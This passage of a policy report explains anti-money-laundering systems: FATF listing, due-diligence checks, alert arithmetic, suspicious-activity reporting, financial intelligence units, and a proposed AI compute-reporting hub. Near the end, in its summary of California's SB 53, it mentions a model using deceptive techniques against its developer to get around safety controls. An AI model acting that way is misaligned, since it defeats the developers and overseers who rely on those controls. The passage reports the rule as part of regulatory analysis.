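Before the American result came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the United States would ever be grey-listed. It was not grey-listed this time. Its ten poor ratings on the Recommendations and two weak outcomes were well below the previous round's thresholds for a review, which were twenty and nine. FATF did object that the Treasury's exemptions had narrowed the ownership law, and that lawyers, accountants and estate agents still had no comprehensive duties against money laundering.

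The consequences were unequal, however. Côte d'Ivoire improved access to ownership information as one of its reforms to get off the list, and Iraq's plan includes stronger beneficial-ownership measures. The United States cut its own ownership reporting, but FATF gave it three years to improve and did not list it. FATF could fairly reply that it lists states for their overall record, and that the US prosecutes far more launderers than either country. But its thresholds are based on counts of ratings, and a rating takes little account of how much money passes through the gap, even though anonymous American companies can do more damage than many weak laws in a country with few banks.

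None of the 18 places on the grey list is a FATF member, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is. Members can still be listed, as Turkey was from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, but no G7 country has ever been on either list. Much of this pattern is because rich countries generally have better-staffed regulators, but they also wrote the standards and supply many of the experts who judge compliance. FATF's new order of priority should bring in fewer poor countries, and in October the plenary also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for states with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

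Nomination leaves more room for politics than ratings do. In 2018 the United States and several European governments pushed to list Pakistan over terrorist financing. Pakistan stayed on the grey list until October 2022 and had to complete 34 action items. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. The 34 items dealt with real gaps, but his remark gave Pakistani politicians good grounds for calling the process political.

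### Russia

Russia was on FATF's first blacklist from 2000 to 2002 and became a member in 2003. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF barred it in June 2022 from leadership roles and from decisions on standards and evaluations. In February 2023, FATF suspended Russia's membership, which it had never done to any member before. FATF said the war violated its principles, and did not claim that Russian banks had stopped checking their customers. Russia must still apply the standards, and it remains in the regional body for Eurasia.

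Ukraine wants FATF to blacklist Russia as well. Its finance ministry argued in 2024 that Russia's partnership treaty with North Korea, which was already under countermeasures, was sufficient grounds. FATF declined that October, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. It took no new step in February 2026 either, according to the Ukrainian financial site Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026), and in October it only continued the suspension. After the 2024 decision, the Russian state agency TASS's *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* claimed that FATF had found "no objective reasons" for blacklisting. It also reported the Russian regulator's view that suspension places no obligations on banks anywhere.

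Suspension from the FATF deprives Russia of a vote and a seat at meetings, whereas blacklisting a country means the FATF tells every other country to treat its transactions as dangerous. Russia's ratings in its last evaluation, in 2019, did not come near the thresholds for listing. Members could have nominated it on other grounds, as they had nominated Pakistan, but listing it would have required a consensus that included China and India, both of which have kept up large-scale trade with Russia. Governments that want stronger measures have had to use their own lists. The EU has put Russia on its list of high-risk countries, which obliges European banks to make extra checks but does not bind banks in China or India.

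## Customer due diligence and the risk-based approach

Evaluations and lists put pressure on governments, but banks do the checking, one customer at a time. For example, a hypothetical company called Harrow Plant buys used construction machinery, sells it abroad and wants a business account. Its five shareholders each own 20 percent.

### From application to account

The bank first establishes that Harrow Plant exists. FATF expects the bank to obtain the company's name, legal form, address and governing documents, the names of its senior managers, and proof of its existence, such as a certificate of incorporation. The bank must also identify the person who submits the application and confirm that the company has authorised him to act for it.

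Next the bank looks for a beneficial owner, following an order set by FATF. It starts with people who own a controlling share. If there are none, or if the bank doubts that the apparent owners are the real ones, it looks for anyone who controls the company in another way, for instance through an agreement to vote the other shareholders' shares. If that search also fails, the bank identifies the senior manager. Nobody at Harrow Plant holds 25 percent of the shares, the usual threshold in Europe and the United States, so the bank may end up recording a managing director who owns nothing. That would be harmless if five cousins really did share the business, but if a criminal had paid five people to hold the shares for him, the record would not name him.

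American banks must verify the identity of a company's declared owners, but National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that this is different from establishing that they own or control the company. Someone paid to hold shares for the real owner would pass the check with a genuine passport.

The bank then asks what the account is for. Harrow Plant replies that it expects about forty payments a month, mostly from buyers in three countries. The bank will later compare the company's transactions with this answer, so a vague answer weakens every later check.

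The bank uses this information to rate the customer's risk. Most banks add up points for the type of customer, the countries involved, the product and the way the customer deals with the bank. FATF's examples of higher risk include non-resident customers, businesses that handle a lot of cash, shareholders who hold shares for somebody else, and ownership that seems too complicated for the business. Its examples of lower risk include companies listed on a stock exchange, public bodies and pension schemes that take contributions from wages. These lists are only guidance and FATF sets no weights, so two banks could score Harrow Plant differently without either breaking a rule.

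The score determines how much work follows. Banks apply lighter checks, which FATF calls simplified measures, to low-risk customers and stricter ones, called enhanced measures, to high-risk customers. FATF gives these examples:

| Part of the check | Simplified | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verify it after the account opens, for instance once transactions pass a set amount | Gather more information and update it more often |
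| Purpose | Infer it from the type of account or transaction | Ask where the money comes from and why the customer is making particular payments |
| Monitoring | Examine fewer transactions, using a reasonable money threshold | Carry out more checks and pick out patterns for examination |

A bank can combine measures from the two columns. It might apply ordinary checks when it accepts Harrow Plant as a customer and enhanced monitoring afterwards, because the company's ownership is simple but its export markets are risky. For a high-risk customer, it may also require a senior manager to approve the relationship.

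A bank must always apply enhanced measures to foreign politicians and senior officials, whom FATF calls politically exposed persons, and to their relatives and close associates. It must do the same for customers from countries where FATF has called for extra checks. It must also freeze the assets of any customer on a UN sanctions list, whatever their risk score. It may not use simplified measures once it suspects a crime. If it thinks further questions would alert a suspect, it may stop asking and report its suspicion instead.

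### Monitoring and the arithmetic of alerts

Once the account is open, software monitors it for patterns the bank has chosen, such as cash deposits just below a reporting threshold or money that arrives and leaves within a day. Suppose Harrow Plant receives $180,000 from a country it never mentioned to the bank and sends nearly all of it on the next morning. The software raises an alert, and an analyst opens the company's file. If she finds an invoice and shipping papers for two excavators, she closes the alert and writes down why. If she finds no explanation, she passes the case to an investigator, who can ask Harrow Plant for documents but mustn't reveal that the bank may report it.

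The investigator or a committee then decides whether to send a report to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that collects these reports. The bank decides separately whether to keep the customer.

The process can break down before anyone makes a judgment. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes firms that install monitoring software without checking that it receives the relevant transactions, and firms that don't review alerts in time.

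Even when the software works, most alerts concern honest customers, because launderers are rare. For example, a hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. If its software flags 80 percent of the launderers and 2 percent of everybody else, it flags 800 launderers and 19,980 honest customers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
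| Honest customers | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

The software catches four launderers in five and wrongly flags only one honest customer in fifty, yet just 800 of its 20,780 alerts, or 3.8 percent, are right. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who launder money, *d* the share of launderers whom the software flags and *f* the share of honest customers whom it flags:

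share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Catching more launderers would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the software flagged all 1,000 launderers, only 4.8 percent of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag only about one in 1,250 honest customers. If there were a tenth as many launderers, 0.4 percent of the original software's alerts would be correct.

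If each alert takes half an hour to review, the bank in the example needs about six full-time employees, who spend nearly all their time on honest customers. An analyst who has correctly closed 25 alerts in a row may close the next one out of habit. The bank also has trouble improving the software, because it can count its false alarms but seldom learns about the 200 launderers it missed.

Banks rarely publish real figures. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported in 2018 that the banks in its survey had reviewed about 16 million alerts the year before and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This 4 percent rate is close to the invented 3.8 percent only by coincidence, because a bank can report a customer who has done nothing wrong and can combine several alerts in one report. The institute also wanted lighter rules,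 so it had an interest in showing how much effort banks wasted. Even so, its figures make the illustration seem plausible.

The same calculation applies to a cloud company looking for forbidden AI training runs, but the company could start with a much smaller group. Suppose only 1,000 customers rent enough computing power to matter, and ten of them are breaking the rules. Equally accurate software would raise about 28 alerts, and eight of them (29 percent) would be correct. Screening only customers above a computing-power threshold would therefore make the alerts more reliable, provided that violators could not split their orders to stay below it.

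### The bank chooses and the supervisor judges

Under FATF's risk-based approach, banks check customers more closely where they judge the risk to be higher and less closely where they judge it to be lower. The case for it is strong. A bank that checked a pension scheme as closely as an offshore shell company would waste most of its effort. Criminals can also learn from fixed rules exactly what to avoid, as launderers did when they split their cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Banks know their customers better than a legislature can, and they can respond to new laundering methods before the law changes.

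Nobody can tell the bank in advance how much checking is enough. The bank assesses its own risks, designs its own controls and decides how closely to examine Harrow Plant. A supervisor reviews those decisions months or years later, perhaps because the company has turned out to belong to a criminal. By then, warning signs that seemed faint when the account opened look obvious. The bank can argue that its decision was reasonable at the time, but the supervisor decides whether to accept that.

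Banks can protect themselves by producing evidence of effort. An examiner can easily see whether a file contains a passport copy, a completed questionnaire and a dated risk score, but it is much harder to tell whether the employee thought carefully about the customer. Banks therefore have good reason to spend money on what examiners can see. Staff learn to complete the file, and a criminal with good documents can get through. The risk-based approach was meant to replace box-ticking with judgment, but it can lead to box-ticking anyway.

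The same uncertainty makes banks too cautious about some customers. Suppose an account like Harrow Plant's earns the bank $500 a year, and the bank estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000 a year, so the bank does better by turning the company away, even though almost all such customers would never cause trouble. Extra checks could lower the risk but could easily cost more than $500. The supervisor will probably never hear of the honest exporters who are refused accounts, and banks are not fined for refusing them. Whole groups of customers can lose their accounts in this way.

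A bank can be both box-ticking and overly cautious. It may, with little thought, accept customers who fit the form and refuse those who come from a country it considers risky or run an unusual business.

In its note on Recommendation 1, FATF advises countries that giving firms discretion is more appropriate in sectors with more capacity and experience in fighting money laundering. Large banks have had decades to build compliance departments, but chip distributors and small cloud companies have had far less time, which is another reason to give them fixed limits instead of a duty to judge their customers.

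### FATF's change of wording

In February 2025 FATF tried to discourage excessive caution by replacing "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its Recommendations, so that measures should now be proportionate to the risk (FATF 2025). It noted that about 1.4 billion people had no bank account and hoped the change would give firms more confidence to use simplified measures. More than 140 organisations and individuals had answered its public consultation.

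Replacing "commensurate" with "proportionate" changes little by itself, because FATF's glossary defines both as a measure that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates the risks". Three other amendments matter more. Countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. Supervisors must consider what a firm has done to reduce its risks, so that they don't push it into unnecessary checks because they only partly understand those risks. Dealing with a customer remotely now counts as a sign of higher risk only if the firm has not taken suitable precautions, which should help people who open accounts by phone.

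Later in 2025 FATF also updated its guidance on financial inclusion, as FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reported. These changes remove some excuses for turning away poor customers. A supervisor can now cite FATF's text when criticising a bank for excessive checks. But the definition still requires that measures work, and a bank whose simplified checks missed a launderer would have to explain why they had seemed sufficient. FATF did not ask countries to penalise unnecessary checks, so a bank still risks much more by checking too little than by checking too much.

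### The American attempt to limit hindsight

The United States has instead proposed to restrict what supervisors may punish. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed a new rule on the anti-money-laundering programs that financial institutions must run. According to DLA Piper (2026), it replaced a July 2024 proposal and carries out parts of a 2020 law that called for risk-based programs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a focus on bad actors, "not burying America's banks in more red tape".

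A program would still have its four traditional parts: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. The important change is to enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that the proposal separates establishing a program from maintaining it, which a bank does by carrying it out "in all material respects". Once a bank has properly established its program, FinCEN (2026) would let bank regulators take certain supervisory or enforcement actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out. Regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions. FinCEN accepts that an effective program cannot catch every illicit transaction.

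The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), it would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones.

If a bank no longer risked punishment for a single missed alert, it could take on more customers like Harrow Plant and spend less time documenting trivial decisions. Lawyers doubt that the proposed rule would remove all the uncertainty. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) predicts that examiners will still assess whether a bank's use of its resources fits its risk assessment. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that much of the helpful explanation is in the proposal's preamble, and it is unclear how much weight the preamble would carry in an enforcement case.

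The opposite danger is that a bank could design an impressive program, carry it out badly and avoid some kinds of enforcement action until the failures became serious. Whether a bank has "established" a program depends partly on its documents, so the rule could reward the paperwork that FinCEN says it wants to reduce. Whether this happens depends on how strictly regulators read "material", which no wording can settle in advance. Meanwhile, regulators are still punishing failures. In August FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services for wilful violations involving its program and its reporting.

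By early December 2026 FinCEN had not issued a final rule. On 17 November it published a separate proposal on customer due diligence, which would make permanent the relief from repeated ownership checks it had granted in February. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), the proposal would also let banks obtain ownership information from third parties if the customer certified its accuracy. Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which many immigrants use instead of a Social Security number, as the required identifier for a beneficial owner.

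This proposal expressly permits banks to ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and right to work but does not generally require them to, which could create the uncertainty that the April rule tries to reduce. A cautious bank may conclude that an examiner will one day ask why it didn't, and start asking every owner or avoiding immigrant-owned businesses. Holland & Knight expects banks to struggle with how to detect and respond to owners who lack the right to work. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

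### What happened when researchers posed as risky customers

Supervisors mostly see files that firms have prepared for inspection. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman instead tested how firms treated customers when the firms did not know anybody was watching. They studied corporate service providers, which set up companies for clients. Many of these companies are shell companies, which have no business of their own and can hide their owners from investigators. FATF's standards call for the providers to identify their customers.

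In 2011 and 2012 the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Nearly half of the providers were in the United States, which the researchers treated mostly as a separate experiment. Every consultant said he wanted a company to limit legal liability, reduce taxes and keep his affairs confidential. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email. Some providers received a low-risk version for comparison. In other versions the customer came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement, or had possible links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money to avoid the rules.

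Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48 percent of the replies, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. One provider told a customer with a terrorist profile that it could arrange anonymity "for an extra $25". Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, and providers in developing countries did at least as well as those in rich ones.

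Providers responded to risk, but hardly in the way FATF intends. They answered fewer of the emails that suggested corruption, but the providers that did reply were less likely than usual to demand certified identity documents. Emails that suggested terrorism also received fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company, but again fewer requests for documents. Careful firms may have ignored the suspicious emails, leaving careless firms to answer them. That would be weak protection, because a criminal can keep writing until a firm agrees. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a firm may be busy or take the email for spam.

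Mentioning the rules in emails to providers made no difference overall, even when the emails also mentioned penalties. However, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens did react to references to international law. Money had a clearer effect, as providers demanded certified documents much less often when a customer offered to pay extra to avoid them.

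The three researchers later studied banks. They set up a dozen companies around the world and used them to send more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks with international connections, asking for corporate accounts. They randomly varied how strongly a company's countries were associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and how much revenue the company promised. They recorded how often banks offered an account and whether the banks followed identification rules.

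Nielson (2021) presented an early version, which described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk" and attributed this to organizational scripts, the standard routines that staff follow whoever the customer is. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024), the published article, reported a slightly milder result. According to the summary in Poliscidata's *Global Experiment*, when the country was riskier, banks offered slightly fewer accounts and complied slightly less with identification rules, while promises of more revenue had no measurable effect. The providers, by contrast, were interested in a premium, but the consultants had offered it for breaking a rule, whereas the companies promised the banks ordinary business.

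The emails show only how a firm first responds, and a bank that replied politely to a risky company might still have refused it after seeing its documents. Any foreign company that writes to a bank out of the blue is also fairly risky by FATF's own list, so the riskier versions may not have stood out much. The experiments therefore can't show how many criminals get accounts, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that firms with discretion will look harder at customers who seem more dangerous.

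The researchers also deceived thousands of firms and took up their staff's time. They defend this as "studying up", research that holds rich and powerful actors to account, and they probably could not have measured compliance accurately if they had announced the test.

*Global Shell Games* found that several countries that regulated corporate service providers had near-perfect records of asking the invented customers for identification. It recommends licensing providers, requiring them by law to collect proof of identity, and auditing whether they do. The United States did not license them at the time. The researchers had to compile their own list of company sellers from Google searches, and governments that deputized chip resellers would likewise need a way to find them all before inspecting them.

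## Suspicious-activity reports, financial intelligence units and a possible AI reporting hub

Suppose Harrow Plant banks in the United States and cannot explain the $180,000 that passed through its account overnight. Its bank has to decide whether to report the payment.

### From the bank to an investigator and abroad

The American filing test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. It generally covers transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must report one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

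- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does;
- the customer arranged the transaction to evade reporting rules, for instance by splitting up cash deposits;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

Harrow Plant's payment meets the last condition, so the bank must file a report even without proof of a crime. The words "reason to suspect" also mean a bank can break the rule when its staff honestly noticed nothing, if a reasonable bank would have been suspicious.

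A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious-activity report after it detects the facts that prompt it, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases, such as suspected terrorist financing, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. According to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), regulators used to suggest that banks file again at least every 90 days while the activity continued. In October 2025, they gave banks more freedom over these repeat reports.

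The bank must keep the report secret from Harrow Plant. A FinCEN (2011) rule makes confidential both the report and any information that would reveal its existence. If Harrow Plant's lawyers demand the bank's files in a lawsuit, the bank must refuse to say whether a report exists and must tell FinCEN about the demand. US law also protects the bank from being sued by its customer over the report. Gunster's *SAR Filers Beware*, a law firm's note, warns that this protection is not absolute, and federal courts disagree on whether the bank must have suspected the customer in good faith to be protected.

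The report goes into a FinCEN database, where it may go unread until someone searches for it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 agencies with access to its search tool and more than 63.9 million searches that year, mostly automated searches by federal agencies with their own connection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that more than 85 percent of federal law enforcement offices had direct access but only 1 percent of local ones did, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*.

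Suppose an agent in the criminal branch of the US Internal Revenue Service is already investigating one of Harrow Plant's shareholders. She searches his name, finds the bank's report and sees that the money went on to a company in Britain. She cannot question a British bank herself, so FinCEN sends a request to the UK's financial intelligence unit (FIU), part of the National Crime Agency. The British unit checks its own reports and may reply with the name of the company's owner. The agent can use the reply as a lead, but she needs British permission to pass it on. To get bank statements that a court will accept, her government has to make a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months.

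### How many reports, and how many get used

Financial institutions in the United States filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* explains that most of the gap exists because the lower figure leaves out corrected reports and repeat reports on continuing activity, which together add about 20 percent. The largest American institutions file more than 500 a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week.

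The UK's financial intelligence unit received 866,616 suspicious-activity reports in the year to March 2025, and banks sent 85 percent of them, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). Some of these reports can also stop money from moving. A British firm that suspects it is holding criminal money commits an offence if it moves the money without first getting consent from the National Crime Agency. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it doesn't reply, the firm is treated as having consent. Firms made 57,666 such requests that year. Decisions took 2.8 days on average, and the requests led to suspects being denied a record £382.6 million, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

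Nobody knows what share of suspicious-activity reports investigators use. GAO found that agencies give FinCEN little information about how they use the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). The available figures suggest opposite conclusions because some count investigations and others count reports.

The reports look valuable when measured by the share of investigations that use them. The tax agency's criminal branch searched FinCEN's data in 94 percent of its cases in fiscal 2025, and 11.7 percent of the investigations it opened began with a bank's filing, nearly always a SAR. The FBI linked SARs or cash reports to 38.8 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of its active investigations into international terrorism.

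Most suspicious-activity reports (SARs) seem to go unused by law enforcement. The subjects of the five FBI programs in FinCEN's table appeared in about 20,100 SARs that year, or 0.4 percent of all those filed. That figure covers one agency in one year, and a report can become useful long after a bank files it. The Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey found that 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, and Europol estimated in 2017 that EU investigators followed up about 10 percent of reports. Agencies also look at few cash transaction reports. American institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and agencies looked at about 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's portal, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Low rates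 don't prove that the reporting is wasteful, since one report in a thousand might expose a cartel. But every report takes work to write and puts a customer's private dealings in a police database.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks have a reason to report too much, because regulators fine them for missing a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer. The economist Előd Takáts (2006) models this incentive in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. A bank handles a payment that may be laundering. The bank can pay to check the payment, which gives it a signal, either suspicious or clean, that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report the payment. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and it investigates reported payments harder than unreported ones. If it discovers that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank.

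The government wants the bank to check every payment and report only the suspicious ones. If the fine is too low, the bank saves money by not checking at all. If it is too high, the bank reports clean payments too, because even a small chance of the fine costs more than filling in a form. The right fine lies between two limits:

(*m* + *p* × *c*) / (*a* × *d* × *i*) ≤ fine ≤ ((1 − *p*) × *c*) / (*a* × (1 − *d*) × *i*)

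Here *a* is the share of payments that are laundering, *d* the accuracy of the signal, *m* the cost of checking a payment, *c* the cost of filing a report, *p* the share of payments that look suspicious, and *i* the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report.

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 unusual payments, of which 100 are laundering, and a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. The signal marks 180 payments as suspicious, half of them laundering, and 820 as clean, 10 of them laundering. Suppose also that a check costs $100, a report costs $50, and the government uncovers 5 percent of unreported laundering. For the bank to report only the suspicious payments, the fine for unreported laundering must be between about $24,200 and $82,000. If the fine is $100,000, the bank reports all 1,000 payments. The government then learns no more than if the bank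 had reported none, and it prosecutes no more launderers than it would with no fine.

If the government takes laundering more seriously and doubles its chance of catching unreported cases, both limits fall by half, so a $50,000 fine that used to work now causes over-reporting. Takáts concludes that fines should go down when the crime becomes more harmful, and he thinks the United States got this wrong after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sometimes no fine works. In the example, this would happen if a check cost $400, because the lower limit would then be above the upper one. Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report so that they think before filing. A $50 fee would be enough to make a suitable fine possible again in that case. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

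His American evidence is consistent with the model but only weakly supports it. The yearly increase in SARs from deposit-taking institutions rose from about 20,000 in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004, while federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But FinCEN's fines for failures to report began only in 2002, after prosecutions had started falling, so he has to rely on broader measures of fines that rose earlier. Federal agents also moved to counter-terrorism after 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions regardless of the quality of the reports.

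Italian studies disagree about whether banks file too many reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 filed about 18 percent more reports afterwards than similar banks that were not inspected. Reports that the Italian FIU rated as important rose about as much as the rest, so the extra reports did not lower average quality. Only inspections that led to some disciplinary action had this effect. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its FIU, which carried out the inspections, and supervisors did not choose banks at random. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied Italy from 2009 to 2012, just after it introduced the risk-based approach, and concluded that bankers probably did report too much. Part of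 that conclusion comes from a theoretical model, because nobody can observe the launderers whom banks missed.

American banks may also file many reports because they attract many criminals. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found that banks under pressure to make profits had laxer reporting policies, which attracted criminal customers and so led to more suspicious activity. Filing many reports can therefore be a sign of neglect as well as excessive caution.

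The best evidence that some reports are useless comes from Britain. Requests for consent peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021. In 2023 the government raised the value below which banks need not ask from £250 to £1,000, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. By 2024–25 requests had fallen by 45 percent, and the money denied to suspects had reached a record. Nearly 400 additional investigators and other staff, funded by a new levy on firms, must account for some of that increase. But the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024) found that the higher threshold had no marked effect on the value of assets denied.

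Takáts's model probably exaggerates the damage that excess reports do in the United States. In the model, a report is just a signal, without details, so a useless one makes every other report less informative. A real SAR contains names and a written account, so an agent who searches for Harrow Plant's shareholder never sees the thousands of pointless reports about other people. Excess reports do more harm when staff must read each one as it arrives, as they would have to if the aim were to prevent something.

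### Where governments put their FIUs

FATF's Recommendation 29 requires each country to have an FIU but leaves its location to the government. Most belong to one of three types.

| Type | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative, in a ministry, central bank or separate agency | FinCEN in the US Treasury, Italy's unit in the Bank of Italy | Stands between banks and the police, so banks trust it more | Usually has to persuade others to investigate |
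| Police | The UK's unit in the National Crime Agency | Can combine reports with police files and act quickly | Firms may hesitate to send vague suspicions straight to the police |
| Judicial, under a prosecutor | Luxembourg | Can freeze money quickly | Exchanging data with units abroad that are not judicial can be harder |

Some countries combine types of FIU. The Dutch unit, for example, is part of the national police but works independently. Firms report "unusual" transactions to it, and it passes on to investigators only those it finds suspicious. This filter protects customers better than the American database does, but it works only if the unit can keep up with the reports.

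Germany moved its FIU from the federal police to the customs service in 2017, and the unit's head left in late 2022 after a backlog of more than 100,000 reports came to light. At the time of FATF's 2019 evaluation, Russia's unit received nearly 20 million reports a year and had about 800 staff, or one for every 25,000 reports. The type of unit a government chooses seems to matter less than whether the unit has enough analysts.

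### The Egmont Group

FIUs exchange information through the Egmont Group, which they founded in 1995 and named after the palace in Brussels where they met. Its 182 members are the units themselves rather than their governments, so Taiwan's FIU can belong. A new unit needs existing members to sponsor it. The sponsors visit to check that the unit is operating and that national law lets it receive reports and share them abroad. They then present its case to the heads of all the member units, who decide together.

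Members communicate over an encrypted network, the Egmont Secure Web. A unit can ask another about a person or company, or send information that nobody requested. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN received 1,131 requests and answered 1,115, made 539 of its own, and received 888 unprompted disclosures. Britain received 1,608 requests, more than any other country. The recipient needs the supplying unit's permission to use the information for another purpose or pass it to anyone else.

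The Egmont Group can cut off a financial intelligence unit that breaks the rules or no longer qualifies. It suspended El Salvador in 2009 because the country's definition of terrorist financing was too narrow, according to Larissa Bernardes's *Egmont Group Suspends El Salvador Citing Faulty Anti-Terrorist Financing Laws*. It suspended El Salvador again in 2018 because the country's unit lacked independence. In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, the group's chair used emergency powers to disconnect Afghanistan's unit, according to the group's *EG Chair Confirms Member Consensus on Expelling FinTRACA from EG Membership*.

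Colombia shows how easily the system can fail. In September 2024 President Gustavo Petro read out on television a confidential document about cash that Colombian police had allegedly paid for Israeli spyware. AML Intelligence's *Egmont Group of FIUs suspends Colombia for allegedly sharing confidential information* (2024) reports that the information had come from another Egmont member and that the group suspended Colombia's access to its secure network. The group cited its charter, which requires units to be free of undue political influence, but the charter could not stop a president from reading out a document his government already held. The suspension hurt Colombian investigators, who lost their best channel for foreign information about drug money.

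Egmont also suspended Russia's FIU in October 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine. The group had already barred the Russian unit from leadership roles and from hosting meetings, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023). Russia's regulator called the suspension political and without legal grounds, TASS reported. Other units lost a secure way to ask about Russian money when they had more reason to do so.

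### The AI reporting duties that already exist

California has the most developed American duty to report AI incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the National Law Review, such incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around safety controls. When there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

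The larger developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymized yearly summaries, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to another National Law Review article.

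The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model crosses the AI Act's computing threshold, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Nearly all of this is self-reporting, not deputization, and a developer with something to hide may not report. The US government came closer to deputizing firms in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. An October 2023 executive order had also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on how operations are counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

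### What an AI hub could collect

An AI agreement could build on these duties by having each member state set up a national unit, with a small international hub to connect them. The reports might look like this:

| Who reports | What they report to their national unit | What the unit shares abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers and server makers | Sales that take a buyer above a set amount of compute, and buyers they refused | Refused buyers and their beneficial owners |
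| Cloud companies | Customers who rent more than the set amount, long jobs that look like training and that the customer cannot explain, and refused customers | Refused customers, and answers to specific requests |
| Data-center operators | Tenants whose power use suggests a large cluster | National totals |
| Developers | Planned training runs above the set amount, and serious incidents | Warnings about incidents, without details of the model's design |

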